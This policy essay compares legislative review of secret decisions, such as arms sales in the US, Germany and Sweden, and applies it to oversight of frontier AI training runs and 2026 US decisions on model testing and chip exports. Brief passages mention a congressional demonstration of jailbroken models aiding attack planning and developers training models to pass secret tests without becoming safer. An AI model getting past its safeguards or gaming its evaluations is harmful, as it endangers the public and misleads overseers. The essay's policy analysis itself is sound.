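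## Secret decisions that wait for legislators' review or consent

Legislators who only receive notice of a secret decision can object to it, investigate it or leak it, but it usually goes ahead. Under some arrangements, the decision has to wait for them. The United States delays large arms sales so that Congress can object. Sweden asks politicians from every party in parliament for confidential advice on sensitive arms exports before deciding whether to allow them. A German commission can stop the surveillance of an individual, but members of the German parliament learn about secret arms exports only after the government has approved them.

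| | US arms sales | Germany's G10 Commission | German arms exports | Sweden's Export Control Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Two foreign affairs committees, then both chambers | Independent members appointed by a parliamentary panel | Any member of parliament who asks | Current or former legislators from every party |
| What they see | Buyer, weapons and value, with more detail in private | The surveillance order and the files behind it | Whether the government approved, and basic facts | All license files |
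| When | 20–40 days informally, then 15 or 30 days | Before surveillance starts | After the final decision | Before the decision, often before a company has a deal |
| Can they block? | Only by passing a law, though a private hold usually causes delay | Yes | No | No |
| Emergency exception | The president can waive the wait | The minister can start first | The government can sometimes refuse to answer | None needed, since the advice doesn't bind |
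| Record | No sale ever blocked by resolution | Could not force the government to hand over a disputed list | Approvals open to questions since 2014 | Six consultations in 2025 |

### Thirty days to object to an arms sale

The Arms Export Control Act requires the president to notify Congress of a large arms sale and then wait before going ahead. For most buyers the wait is 30 calendar days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024). It applies to major defense equipment worth at least $14 million and to other weapons or services worth at least $50 million. For NATO members and five other partners, including Japan and Israel, the wait is 15 days and the dollar thresholds are higher. Days when Congress is in recess count toward the wait.

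The more important review happens earlier and rests on custom. In February 1976 the Defense Department promised Congress classified advance notice of major sales. Since 2012 the State Department has given the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee 20 to 40 days, depending on the weapon and the buyer, to ask questions in private. Any one of four people, the chair and ranking member of each committee, can stall a sale worth billions of dollars by placing a hold on it. The hold has no legal force, but the State Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that officials generally don't send the formal notice while one is in place.

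Once the formal notice arrives, the sale is usually public and any senator can propose a resolution to stop it. If the Senate committee has not reported on the resolution within ten days, a supporter can ask the full Senate to take it up, and debate cannot last more than ten hours. The House has no similar procedure for bypassing its committee, so the committee can block a resolution by not acting on it.

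Congress has never blocked a sale with one of these resolutions. It has had more success by threatening to obstruct sales. In 2016 members objected to using American aid to help Pakistan buy eight F-16 fighters. The State Department told Pakistan to use its own money, and the offer expired when Pakistan did not accept it in time.

**How presidents get around the review**

The president can skip the waiting period by declaring that an emergency requires the sale and giving Congress a detailed justification. In May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo did this for 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22, and the House passed three of them. President Trump vetoed those three, and the Senate failed to override him. The Biden administration used the same provision in 2022 for ammunition for Ukraine and twice in December 2023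 for tank and artillery ammunition for Israel.

An administration can also ignore a hold. In February 2025 the Trump administration sent Congress formal notice of more than $7 billion in bombs and missiles for Israel before Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, had finished the informal review. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then declared an emergency to speed up about $4 billion in military aid to Israel. In January 2026 Meeks complained that the administration had again cut the informal review short, this time for more than $6 billion in sales to Israel. Rubio used the emergency provision again in March, after the war with Iran began.

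Some of these emergencies were probably real, since Ukraine and Israel were both at war and using up ammunition. But the 2019 package included an agreement to manufacture bomb parts in Saudi Arabia, which is hard to describe as urgent. The president decides what counts as an emergency, and Congress can correct a bad decision only by passing a law. A hold is even easier to bypass, and works mainly on administrations that expect to need the committee's goodwill later.

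The arms sales law does have a rule on upgrades that would suit compute. For ten years after a notice, the president must tell the committees at least 45 days before delivering a weapon that is more capable or more sensitive than the one in the notice. A large enough upgrade requires a new notice and a new wait. A similar rule for training runs, which no legislature has yet written, would stop a developer from getting a modest run through review and then greatly expanding it without another review.

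### Why Congress cannot keep a veto for itself

Congress used to have more power over arms sales. Under a 1974 law, the two chambers could stop a sale with a concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president for signature. In October 1981 the House voted to block the sale of AWACS radar planes to Saudi Arabia. The Senate came close to doing the same, but Reagan won it over with written promises about the sale. Congress later required him to certify, before the planes were delivered, that he had kept those promises.

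The Supreme Court took this power away in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case. Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had stayed in the United States after his visa expired. An immigration judge let him stay under a law that allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such decisions. In December 1975, without debate or a recorded vote, the House overruled the decisions letting Chadha and five other people stay.

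The Court held 7–2 that the House could not do this. The House had in effect legislated, because it had changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. The Constitution allows that only if both chambers pass the same measure and present it to the president, who can veto it. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result for a narrower reason, which was that the House had acted like a court by deciding whether particular people met a legal standard, but without giving them a court's protections. A congressional vote on one company's training run would be open to the same objection.

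Justice Byron White dissented. Nearly 200 statutes contained a legislative veto, and he thought Congress needed it to control the enormous powers it had delegated. Without it, he wrote, Congress faced a "Hobson's choice" between trying to write every detail into law and handing over power without controlling how officials used it. His worry applies to compute, where the technology changes too fast for detailed statutes.

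In early 1986 Congress rewrote the arms sales law to require a joint resolution to block a sale, which the president can veto. That April, Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoon missiles and 200 Stinger launchers with reloads. Within 30 days, the Senate voted 73 to 22 against the sale and the House voted 356 to 62 against it. Under the old law, those votes would have blocked it. Reagan vetoed the resolution and dropped the Stingers to win votes. The Senate then fell one vote short of overriding him, 66 to 34, and the Saudis got the Sidewinders and Harpoons.

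If every member votes, a concurrent resolution needs the votes of 218 representatives and 51 senators to pass. Blocking a sale over the president's veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 34 senators are enough to sustain the veto.

**A legislator with a key**

*Chadha* makes it very unlikely that a member of Congress could be a keyholder. Congress later handed Washington's two airports to a regional authority but created a board of nine of its own members who could veto the authority's major decisions. The Court struck the board down 6–3 in 1991, closing the most obvious loophole. It reasoned that members of Congress could not exercise the veto if it was an executive power, and had to pass a law to exercise it if it was a legislative one. A legislator who refused to sign for a training run would be in much the same position as that board, since the refusal would stop a company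 from doing something that no law prohibited. No court has considered such a key, so this is an inference from the two cases.

Congress could legally reverse the default by banning the largest runs until it passed a law approving each one. That would give it real control, but bills fail for many reasons unrelated to their merits, and a budget dispute could delay a harmless run for years.

In practice, committee vetoes survived the ruling. Louis Fisher of the Congressional Research Service counted more than 400 new ones that Congress had written into law by 2005. They have no legal force, but agencies often obey them because the same committees control their funding. Keyholders in a public agency might give in to a similar informal hold, but a private auditor or a foreign government with a key would have much less reason to.

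### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress has considered applying the arms sales procedure to AI chips. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 19, 2025, while the Trump administration was preparing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The draft covered every chip at least as capable as Nvidia's weaker H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025).

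The AI OVERWATCH Act would have required the administration to notify Congress before approving exports of certain AI chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or the Maduro government in Venezuela. Congress would have had 30 days to block an export with a joint resolution, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. The bill would also have cancelled existing licenses and paused new ones until the administration submitted a national security strategy.

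After *Chadha*, the president would have the veto, although Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* described the review as a veto for Congress. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, more accurately compared the review to the process for arms sales. That process has never stopped a sale, and there is little reason to think the review would stop a chip sale that a president wanted. Its main benefit would be that legislators would know about each license before the chips left, whereas the scale of the H200 approvals became public only when Mast released licensing records in November 2026.

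The committee approved the bill in January 2026, according to w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* (2026). Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, followed with a Senate version on April 30. Their bill kept the 30-day notice and added an outright ban on exporting the most capable chips to adversaries, according to FDD Action (2026). By early November, the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the act, and the White House had added provisions against Chinese companies using American chips in overseas data centers, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

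Accounts of the November revision differ. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and on remote access to them. In early December Eastland reported that the act would block sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. The text may have changed in between, or one of the reports may be wrong. Neither mentions the 30-day review, which made the bill resemble an arms sales law, so it is unclear whether the bill still includes it.

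By then the act was headed for the same final defense bill as the Chip Security Act. Nvidia and the White House had gotten a related measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the previous year's defense bill. This act survived the negotiations between the chambers with few changes, according to Eastland's sources, but Congress had not yet passed the bill or released its text.

If only the ban survives, Congress will have chosen a less flexible but more reliable method. A ban is a law, so *Chadha* doesn't prevent it, and nobody in Congress has to read a secret file to enforce it. But legislators must decide in advance which chips are too dangerous. If they drew the line at Blackwell, the H200 would fall below it, and officials could keep licensing it case by case. A review would be useful for those decisions. The act also deals with exports and foreign access, so it would not give anyone a say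 over a training run inside the United States.

### Germany's G10 Commission

A German intelligence agency that wants to tap someone's phone needs an order from a minister and, before the tapping starts, the agreement of the G10 Commission. The commission is named after Article 10 of the German constitution, which protects the privacy of mail and telecommunications. Since 1968 it has done work that judges do in many countries. The commission's members are appointed by the Parliamentary Oversight Panel, a committee of the Bundestag (the lower house of parliament) that oversees the intelligence services. They don't have to be legislators, and nobody may give them instructions.

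The commission decides whether each measure is lawful and necessary. If it decides that a measure is not, the minister must cancel it. The European Court of Human Rights described an earlier version of the procedure in *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006). Under that version, the minister told the commission each month about measures he had ordered but not yet carried out. If a delay might defeat a measure's purpose, he could start it first and tell the commission afterward. The commission could also act on a complaint or on its own initiative.

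The commission has better staff support than the Gang of Eight has in a restricted briefing. Under its rules of procedure, published by the Bundestag, employees of the parliamentary administration can use the commission's inspection powers on its behalf and attend its meetings. If a member is absent, a deputy votes instead, normally the one who has served longest. Compute keyholders would need a similar rule for absences if all of them had to sign.

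The commission can forbid the government to tap a person's phone, but this power has not guaranteed it access to information. In 2015 it asked for a list of search terms that the American NSA had supplied to Germany's foreign intelligence service and that might have affected many people. The government refused, and the commission sued. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed the case because the commission was not the kind of body that could bring one. The court did not decide whether the commission should see the list.

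The Berlin policy institute interface reports that a pending reform could abolish the commission and transfer its authorizing work to the Independent Control Council, a newer body of senior judges and lawyers. That would probably bring more legal experience and full-time attention, but it would move the decision further from parliament.

An American version would have to appoint its members differently. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court ruled that congressional leaders could not appoint officials who enforce the law. A US commission with the power to stop training runs would therefore need members nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, or appointed by another executive official or a court. Keyholders would also have a harder job than the G10 Commission, because they would have to judge a forecast about a model that nobody had built yet, rather than whether the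 evidence against one person justifies listening to that person's calls.

### What the Bundestag may learn about arms exports

In July 2011 the German press reported that the government had secretly agreed to let Saudi Arabia buy 200 Leopard 2 tanks. Three Green members of the Bundestag, Hans-Christian Ströbele, Katja Keul and Claudia Roth, asked about that deal and about weapons for Algeria. The government would not answer questions about specific approvals, saying that the Federal Security Council, a cabinet committee under the chancellor that makes the most sensitive export decisions, had to keep its work secret. The three members sued, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2014) partly agreed with them.

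An arms company often begins with an advance query, asking whether the government would be likely to allow a deal. The answer isn't binding, but if it is favorable, the company negotiates the deal and later applies formally, and the council makes a final decision. The Federal Constitutional Court allowed parliament to ask questions only after that decision (*Right of Bundestag members to be informed of exports of military equipment*, 2014).

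After an approval, a member who asks is entitled to know that the government approved the export, the type and number of weapons, the buying country, the German companies involved and the total value of the deal. The government can withhold its reasons, the council's discussions and its members' votes, and trade secrets such as the price of a single tank. In exceptional cases it can refuse even to confirm an approval, but it must explain why.

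The court protected the earlier stages partly because disclosure could let a competitor steal the deal, lead another country to try to stop it, or insult the buyer if the government refused. Its broader, constitutional reason was that members who knew about a favorable answer to an advance query could press the government to change its mind before the final decision. Parliament would then "co-govern" on a matter that the constitution leaves to the government alone, using its power to check decisions to help make them.

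Critics thought the court had made parliament's role nearly useless. DW's *Faint-hearted judges*, a commentary on the ruling, argued that members must be able to join the discussion before tanks go to a crisis area or to a government that abuses human rights, and that telling them afterward is not enough. The advance query strengthens this objection, because a government that has encouraged a company to negotiate for months will find it awkward to say no at the end. Much of the decision may therefore be over before parliament can ask about it.

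The court also considered sharing the secrets with only a small committee, as the United States does, but rejected this for arms exports. Members outside the committee would lose part of their right to question the government, which the court would accept only in rare cases where it was absolutely necessary. Committee members could not use the secrets in public debate. The court pointed out that the opposition asks most of these questions and needs publicity to have any effect.

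This is a serious criticism of the intelligence committees, and Senator Wyden's long struggle to warn Americans about telephone records supports it. But it applies less to hazardous AI information. The public gains very little from reading a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, so confining that information to a small committee would harm democracy less than confining the details of a tank sale. Votes and general reasons are closer to the facts the German court wanted members to be able to discuss.

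The same court requires parliamentary consent when the government sends soldiers abroad. The Federal Constitutional Court's *On the scope of the requirement of parliamentary approval for deployments* (2015) confirms that the Bundestag must approve every deployment of armed forces, however small its military importance, although the government can act first in imminent danger. The case arose from the evacuation of German and other citizens from Libya in February 2011. The mission ended within hours, and the court held that the government did not have to seek approval afterward but had to inform the Bundestag. The judges therefore did not consider prior consent incompatible with good oversight. They thought the constitution gave parliament a share in decisions about deploying troops, but not in those about tank exports.

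### Sweden asks before the deal

Swedish politicians have given confidential advice on possible arms exports since the mid-1980s, often before a company has signed anything, which is almost exactly what the German court wanted to avoid. They sit on the Export Control Council, which took its present form in 1996, when Sweden created the Inspectorate of Strategic Products (ISP), the agency that decides on most export licenses.

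Every party in parliament has a seat on the council. In 2025 the council had 12 members and eight deputies, and all but one of the members were sitting legislators, according to the Swedish Government's *Strategic Export Controls in 2025* (2026). The head of the ISP chairs the council and chooses most of the cases. At meetings, the foreign ministry assesses the country that wants the weapons, the defense ministry explains what the export would mean for Swedish defense, and the members give their opinions. The head of the ISP must consult the council before the agency passes an application up to the government for a decision.

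The members cannot block an export, but they have unrestricted access to the documents in every license application, and the ISP's head reports all its decisions to them. So they can find out, at least afterward, if the agency handled a controversial case without asking them. This puts them in a much better position than American committee members who depend on an agency's briefing.

The council met five times in 2025 and gave advice on six matters, all involving military equipment. ISP's annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*, lists 2,952 new military equipment cases, so the council discussed about one for every 490 that came in. This may be sensible, since many cases are routine and each discussion sets a precedent for others. But ISP, the agency the council advises, also decides which questions to ask it. Keyholders with the same freedom could bring legislators the cases where they expected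 agreement and leave out those they would rather not discuss.

The discussions stay secret because a company could lose business if rivals learned of its plans. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the ISP follows the advice, or whether the politicians have ever persuaded it to reject a sale. The Swedish government says the system is meant to build broad agreement and keep policy steady when governments change, and it probably helps. But broad agreement is desirable only if the policy is right, and parties that have all agreed in private have less reason to check whether it is.

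### Control or shared blame

The German court's worry about co-governing has a practical side, since a legislator who agreed to a decision has a personal reason to defend it when it goes wrong. If that legislator later sits on the investigating committee, the committee may go easy on everyone involved. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which saw many decisions before they took effect, is only weak evidence of this because its members were enthusiastic about nuclear power anyway.

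Arms sales are a clearer example of the pressure. For months in 2024, Meeks held up a sale of F-15 fighters to Israel worth more than $18 billion. He and the Democratic chair of the Senate committee gave way after heavy pressure from the Biden administration, according to the *Washington Post*. After that, neither could easily present the sale as something the administration had done without Congress. A member who had only been notified would have been freer to criticize it.

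The people waiting for a decision also have a reason to pay a legislator who can delay it. In 2024 a jury convicted Senator Robert Menendez, a former chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, of taking bribes and acting as an agent of Egypt. Prosecutors said that in 2018 he had privately sent word that he would sign off on $99 million of tank ammunition for Egypt. A legislator who was only told about the sale afterward would have had no approval to sell. The companies that want to train frontier models have far more money at stake than most arms buyers, so a legislator who could informally hold up their training runs would be an obvious target for lobbying and perhaps bribery.

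The argument for requiring consent is that legislators who only receive notice already share some of the blame, as the leaders briefed on President George W. Bush's surveillance program found. If officials are going to deflect criticism by saying they informed legislators, the legislators might as well have the right to refuse. Requiring consent also forces someone to take a position, whereas every member of Congress can claim to have had doubts about an arms sale when the 30-day review period ends without a vote.

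Early involvement can also prevent harm. The Senate's study of CIA detention came too late to do that, and an investigation into a reckless training run might too, for example if someone had already copied the model's weights. When a decision can't be reversed, it seems reasonable to accept some loss of independence for a real chance to stop it.

Germany's surveillance system avoids much of this trade-off by having the G10 Commission authorize individual measures while the Parliamentary Oversight Panel oversees the agencies as a whole. The legislators on the panel therefore don't have to defend wiretaps they approved themselves. The separation is incomplete, because the panel appoints the commission's members and their carelessness would reflect badly on the panel. This arrangement is still better than asking the same few people to consent to a decision and then judge it.

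A compute scheme could divide the work in the same way, though no one has tested this for AI. Keyholders outside the legislature would approve or refuse each run, and legislators would examine the reasons for decisions they had not agreed to beforehand. If legislators also wanted a say before the decision, as in Sweden, those who advised on a run could stay off any committee that later investigated it.

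## How Congress learns about secret decisions on frontier AI

In 2026 the US government began making secret decisions about frontier AI models and the chips that run them. How Congress has learned about these decisions gives some idea of how it would learn about a keyholder's reasons. Section 3093 requires the president to report covert actions to Congress, but no statute requires the same for these decisions, so members have relied on letters, voluntary briefings, records requests and the press.

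### A confidential testing framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on AI and security. It asks developers to let the government test their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order also provides for classified benchmarks, or standard tests, which the NSA administers, according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

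Developers don't have to take part. UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence* quotes a clause under which the order authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement" for new models. So government testers who find a serious weakness can warn the developer, but the order gives them no power to stop the release. Testers also see a model only after the developer has trained it, whereas keyholders would have to decide before the training run.

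Agencies had until August 1 to design the framework for these tests, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The White House met the deadline but did not publish the framework. It said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies facing the tests, and had no plans to release the details, Semafor reported.

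Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had submitted its new Astra model and that the process had been "productive," but outsiders had no way to check what the testers found.

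**The case for secrecy**

Semafor's columnist argued that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities. That could help it attack and defend computer networks, work a government would want to keep private anyway. He also suspected that there was little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. Another argument for secrecy is that a developer who knew the test questions could train a model to pass without making it safer.

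Critics find the arrangement hard to trust. The same column conceded that regulators don't use secret methods to approve medicines or secret tests to check cars. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to release the framework, arguing that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

The arguments for secrecy are good for the test questions and the weaknesses that testers discover. They are much weaker for the rest of the framework, such as which models qualify and what officials do when a model performs badly, because publishing those rules would hardly help an attacker. The order told citizens that a framework would exist, but they can't approve its standards without seeing them, so it meets only part of Gutmann and Thompson's test for acceptable secrecy.

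Keeping the framework from Congress would be even harder to justify, since the intelligence committees handle NSA secrets every week. The framework was still unreleased on October 6, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported another request for answers. No committee is publicly known to have received it since, although officials could have shown it to one privately.

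Members of the intelligence committees might claim a right to see at least the NSA's part, because Section 3092 requires agencies to keep those committees informed of intelligence activities. The administration could reply that testing a company's product is not an intelligence activity, even when an intelligence agency does it. Both arguments are guesses, since neither side seems to have made its case in public.

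### Letters and unanswered questions

Companies have had to comply with some of the government's decisions about AI. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that by early August 2026 the administration had forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those living in the United States. OpenAI had also limited public access to its GPT-5.6 model after talks with the administration.

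The Anthropic restriction is the closest existing example of a keyholder's refusal. Officials decided who could use a finished model, and even senators complained that they could not see how the process worked. The important difference is that Anthropic's customers noticed the restriction at once, whereas they would not have noticed a quiet decision to leave a model alone.

Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, wrote to the administration on August 3 asking for "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary," explaining its policy on limiting access to advanced models. Congress handles the intelligence budget similarly, with a public bill and a secret annex. The format is sensible for AI too, because the public can read the rule while legislators with access to the annex read the dangerous details.

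The senators called the process a "black box" and warned that customers who feared a sudden cutoff might turn to Chinese models. They wanted Congress and the administration to write a public framework into law. They asked for an answer within 30 days, but no reply has become public.

Other Democrats made requests of their own over the following months:

| When | Who asked | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
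| Early August | Five senators | The policy on restricting access to models, with a classified annex if needed |
| Mid-September | Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer | A classified briefing for all senators |
| Early October | Two senators | An explanation of industry's influence on the testing framework |
| Before November 11 | Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia | A closed-door briefing on the president's use of AI chatbots |

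Schumer wanted officials to explain how they test frontier models, how they keep advanced technology from China, and how they would defend hospitals, power grids and other services against AI-enabled attacks. In his statement, he did not say when the briefing would take place or who would attend, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), a story on a local New York news site.

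Briefing the whole Senate would avoid the main weakness of telling only the Gang of Eight, because every senator would hear the same account and could discuss it with the others. But officials would still choose what to say, and 100 senators sharing an hour would have little time for follow-up questions. Senators would learn more if their cleared staff could read the framework beforehand.

The problem extends beyond testing. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, Raskin and Garcia's letter cited reports that Trump had asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. The lawmakers also asked how the White House records its staff's questions to chatbots and the answers. Without those records, a later inquiry into a covert action could miss part of the advice behind it.

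These legislators all belonged to the minority party, so they controlled no committee that could issue a subpoena. They could embarrass the administration by publishing a letter, but the administration could ignore them with little consequence, at least until the November elections.

### Briefings from the companies

Congress can also get information directly from developers. In April 2026, before Trump's order, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff in separate classified sessions on their new models and the consequences for cybersecurity, according to A News, a Turkish outlet relaying a report by Axios. Anthropic was then holding back its Mythos Preview model because it could do damage by exploiting security flaws. OpenAI was giving different groups of users different levels of access to its GPT-5.4-Cyber model.

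Axios described the sessions as some of the first lawmakers had held with the two companies about the cyber threats from their new models. A committee aide called the briefings "proactive engagement with these companies" on their recent models. The sessions also touched on a White House memo alleging that China was copying American models on an "industrial" scale.

At about the same time, committee members attended a separate briefing on jailbroken models, whose safeguards users have removed or bypassed. The presenters showed how such a model could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger, a Republican, later said that what he saw after "a short amount of time typing in questions" was very scary.

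A demonstration of an AI model can teach legislators more than a summary can, because they see the model's answers directly. Members of the intelligence committees rarely get anything comparable from the CIA. But the presenter still picks the examples, and legislators can't tell from one frightening answer how often the model would give such answers or how much they would help a criminal.

Company briefings let congressional staff compare developers' accounts with what federal agencies tell them, and separate sessions let staff compare rival developers' claims. But the briefings are voluntary. A developer with good news has every reason to visit the committee, while one whose tests went badly can wait and choose which committee to approach. The briefings are still worth accepting, but legislators could not build a dependable system on them.

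### The testing center moves closer to the White House

The federal government tests AI models at a small Commerce Department center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which could in principle give Congress an independent view. Two former officials said CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The details are uncertain because the officials spoke anonymously and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the center.

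CAISSI was already short of money and stable leadership. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. A new director arrived in April and left within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of its parent institute is now also its acting director. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August.

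Supporters of the closer relationship think it could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Critics worry that the White House might suppress or soften findings the technology industry dislikes. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration is framing model safety as a national security matter that requires executive discretion and secrecy.

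Both sides could be right about the center, but the change probably weakens congressional oversight. Commerce Department officials regularly testify to committees that control their budget. White House advisers testify much less often, and presidents claim a privilege to keep their advice confidential. In the 1980s the National Security Council staff took over the contra program partly to keep it out of the committees' view. Nobody has shown a similar motive here, but an informal arrangement is also harder for committees to see, because no official has to announce it or explain it to legislators.

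Trump has also put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, named for the president's preferred term for AI. The intelligence committees already oversee Clayton's office, so his appointment might give them a way to ask about AI decisions. It could equally encourage him to treat ordinary safety findings as intelligence secrets, which would keep those findings from the committees responsible for consumers and commerce.

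### What the chip licenses revealed

Congress has learned much more about chip exports than about model testing. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. On November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the Commerce Department's licensing records. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11 the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Tencent had permission to buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies.

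None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted its H200 shipments to China. The approvals still show what officials were willing to allow. Anyone can now compare the list of buyers with the Pentagon's list, whereas members of Congress would have had to remember the names from a briefing.

Congress has a legal right to information about export licenses, but no equivalent right for AI testing. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department must give license information to a relevant committee when its chair or ranking member requests it. Members may publish information that companies submitted in confidence only if the full committee decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. Because the ranking member can also make requests, a chair who wants to protect the president can't block the minority's access to the records.

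Mast, a Republican, published records that embarrassed a Republican administration, so party loyalty does not always prevent disclosure. But he published them after the election, at the height of a scandal about Nvidia, and 12 days after the *New York Times* reported that Commerce had approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or assemblers. The records were also more than six months old, a delay that the review period in the AI OVERWATCH Act was meant to prevent.

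Licensing records cover only sales for which someone sought permission. Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. A list of licenses for Chinese buyers would not reveal such sales. According to the *Times*, Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

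### The Nvidia briefing and the missing committee

On October 29 the *Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Other outlets soon reported that officials disagreed about this, and the Justice Department said it had not concluded that she was a spy.

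*US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang* (Deutscher, 2026) summarizes newspaper accounts of a classified briefing that the FBI, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave to staff of both intelligence committees on November 24. The officials did not dispute that Huang had gathered information for China, but they said there was no evidence that China's main spy agency had told her to begin the relationship. They described a businessman believed to be her husband as a more significant figure.

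The officials left out the most sensitive intelligence about her. They also did not provide a classified memo on the relationship, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio had supervised. The staff knew enough to ask for a copy, which put them in a better position than Jane Harman was in during the briefings she compared to a game of 20 questions, but knowing about the memo did not oblige the officials to provide it.

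Accounts of the briefing reached the *Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* within about a day. Presidents who say Congress leaks will presumably cite this, but the sources could have come from any of the agencies in the room. The disclosures may even have helped the agencies by correcting the impression that the government had proof of a Chinese plot to seduce a chief executive.

**Who could question Huang**

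Three House committees were going to question Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in a closed, transcribed interview on December 1, but House Republicans removed the Intelligence Committee, leaving the Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China. Jim Himes, the Intelligence Committee's top Democrat, wanted to attend and said his committee's regular briefings made it "uniquely positioned" to ask how Nvidia's chips had reached China (Solender and Curi, 2026, *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang*).

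Rick Crawford, the Intelligence Committee's Republican chair, replied that classified material could come out in an unclassified interview. His spokesperson said the committee would hold a separate classified session (*House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing*, International Business Times Australia, 2026). A Democratic spokesperson said Crawford had not yet formally requested a classified session.

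Crawford's worry is reasonable, because a member who knows a secret can reveal it by asking a well-informed question. But his solution kept much of the secret evidence out of the questioning. If Huang said something that conflicted with an intelligence report, a questioner who had not read the report would have no reason to challenge him. The separation was probably incomplete, since Raja Krishnamoorthi, one of the four lawmakers due to question Huang, also sat on the Intelligence Committee in 2025. A classified interview soon afterward, in which members had the first transcript, would have solved most of the problem.

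Huang also testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. His two appearances did little to reassure lawmakers, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### Proposals for an AI committee

Several senators want Congress to have a committee devoted to AI. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Senate leaders on September 9 to create a bipartisan select committee, a special panel drawn from one chamber, when the new Congress begins. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar request on September 24 (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and John Hickenlooper of Colorado followed on November 19. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for the Democratic leadership, responded by proposing a bipartisan joint committee of senators and representatives.

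The committee Luján proposed would hold hearings, recommend policies and coordinate the Senate's work on AI. He argued that AI falls under so many committees, from energy to financial markets, that none can follow it all. He wrote that task forces and caucuses had helped members learn but could not build expertise or sustain oversight as a lasting institution could. He did not specify in his letter who would sit on the committee or exactly what it would control.

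Hickenlooper wanted a committee with "power and resources," but his letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026) doesn't mention classified files or staff with security clearances. *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Van Hollen said his joint committee would complement the existing committees without taking over their legislative work. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that he also wanted to strengthen the existing committees' oversight of AI companies. Press accounts of Van Hollen's and Gallego's plans don't mention any arrangements for handling secrets.

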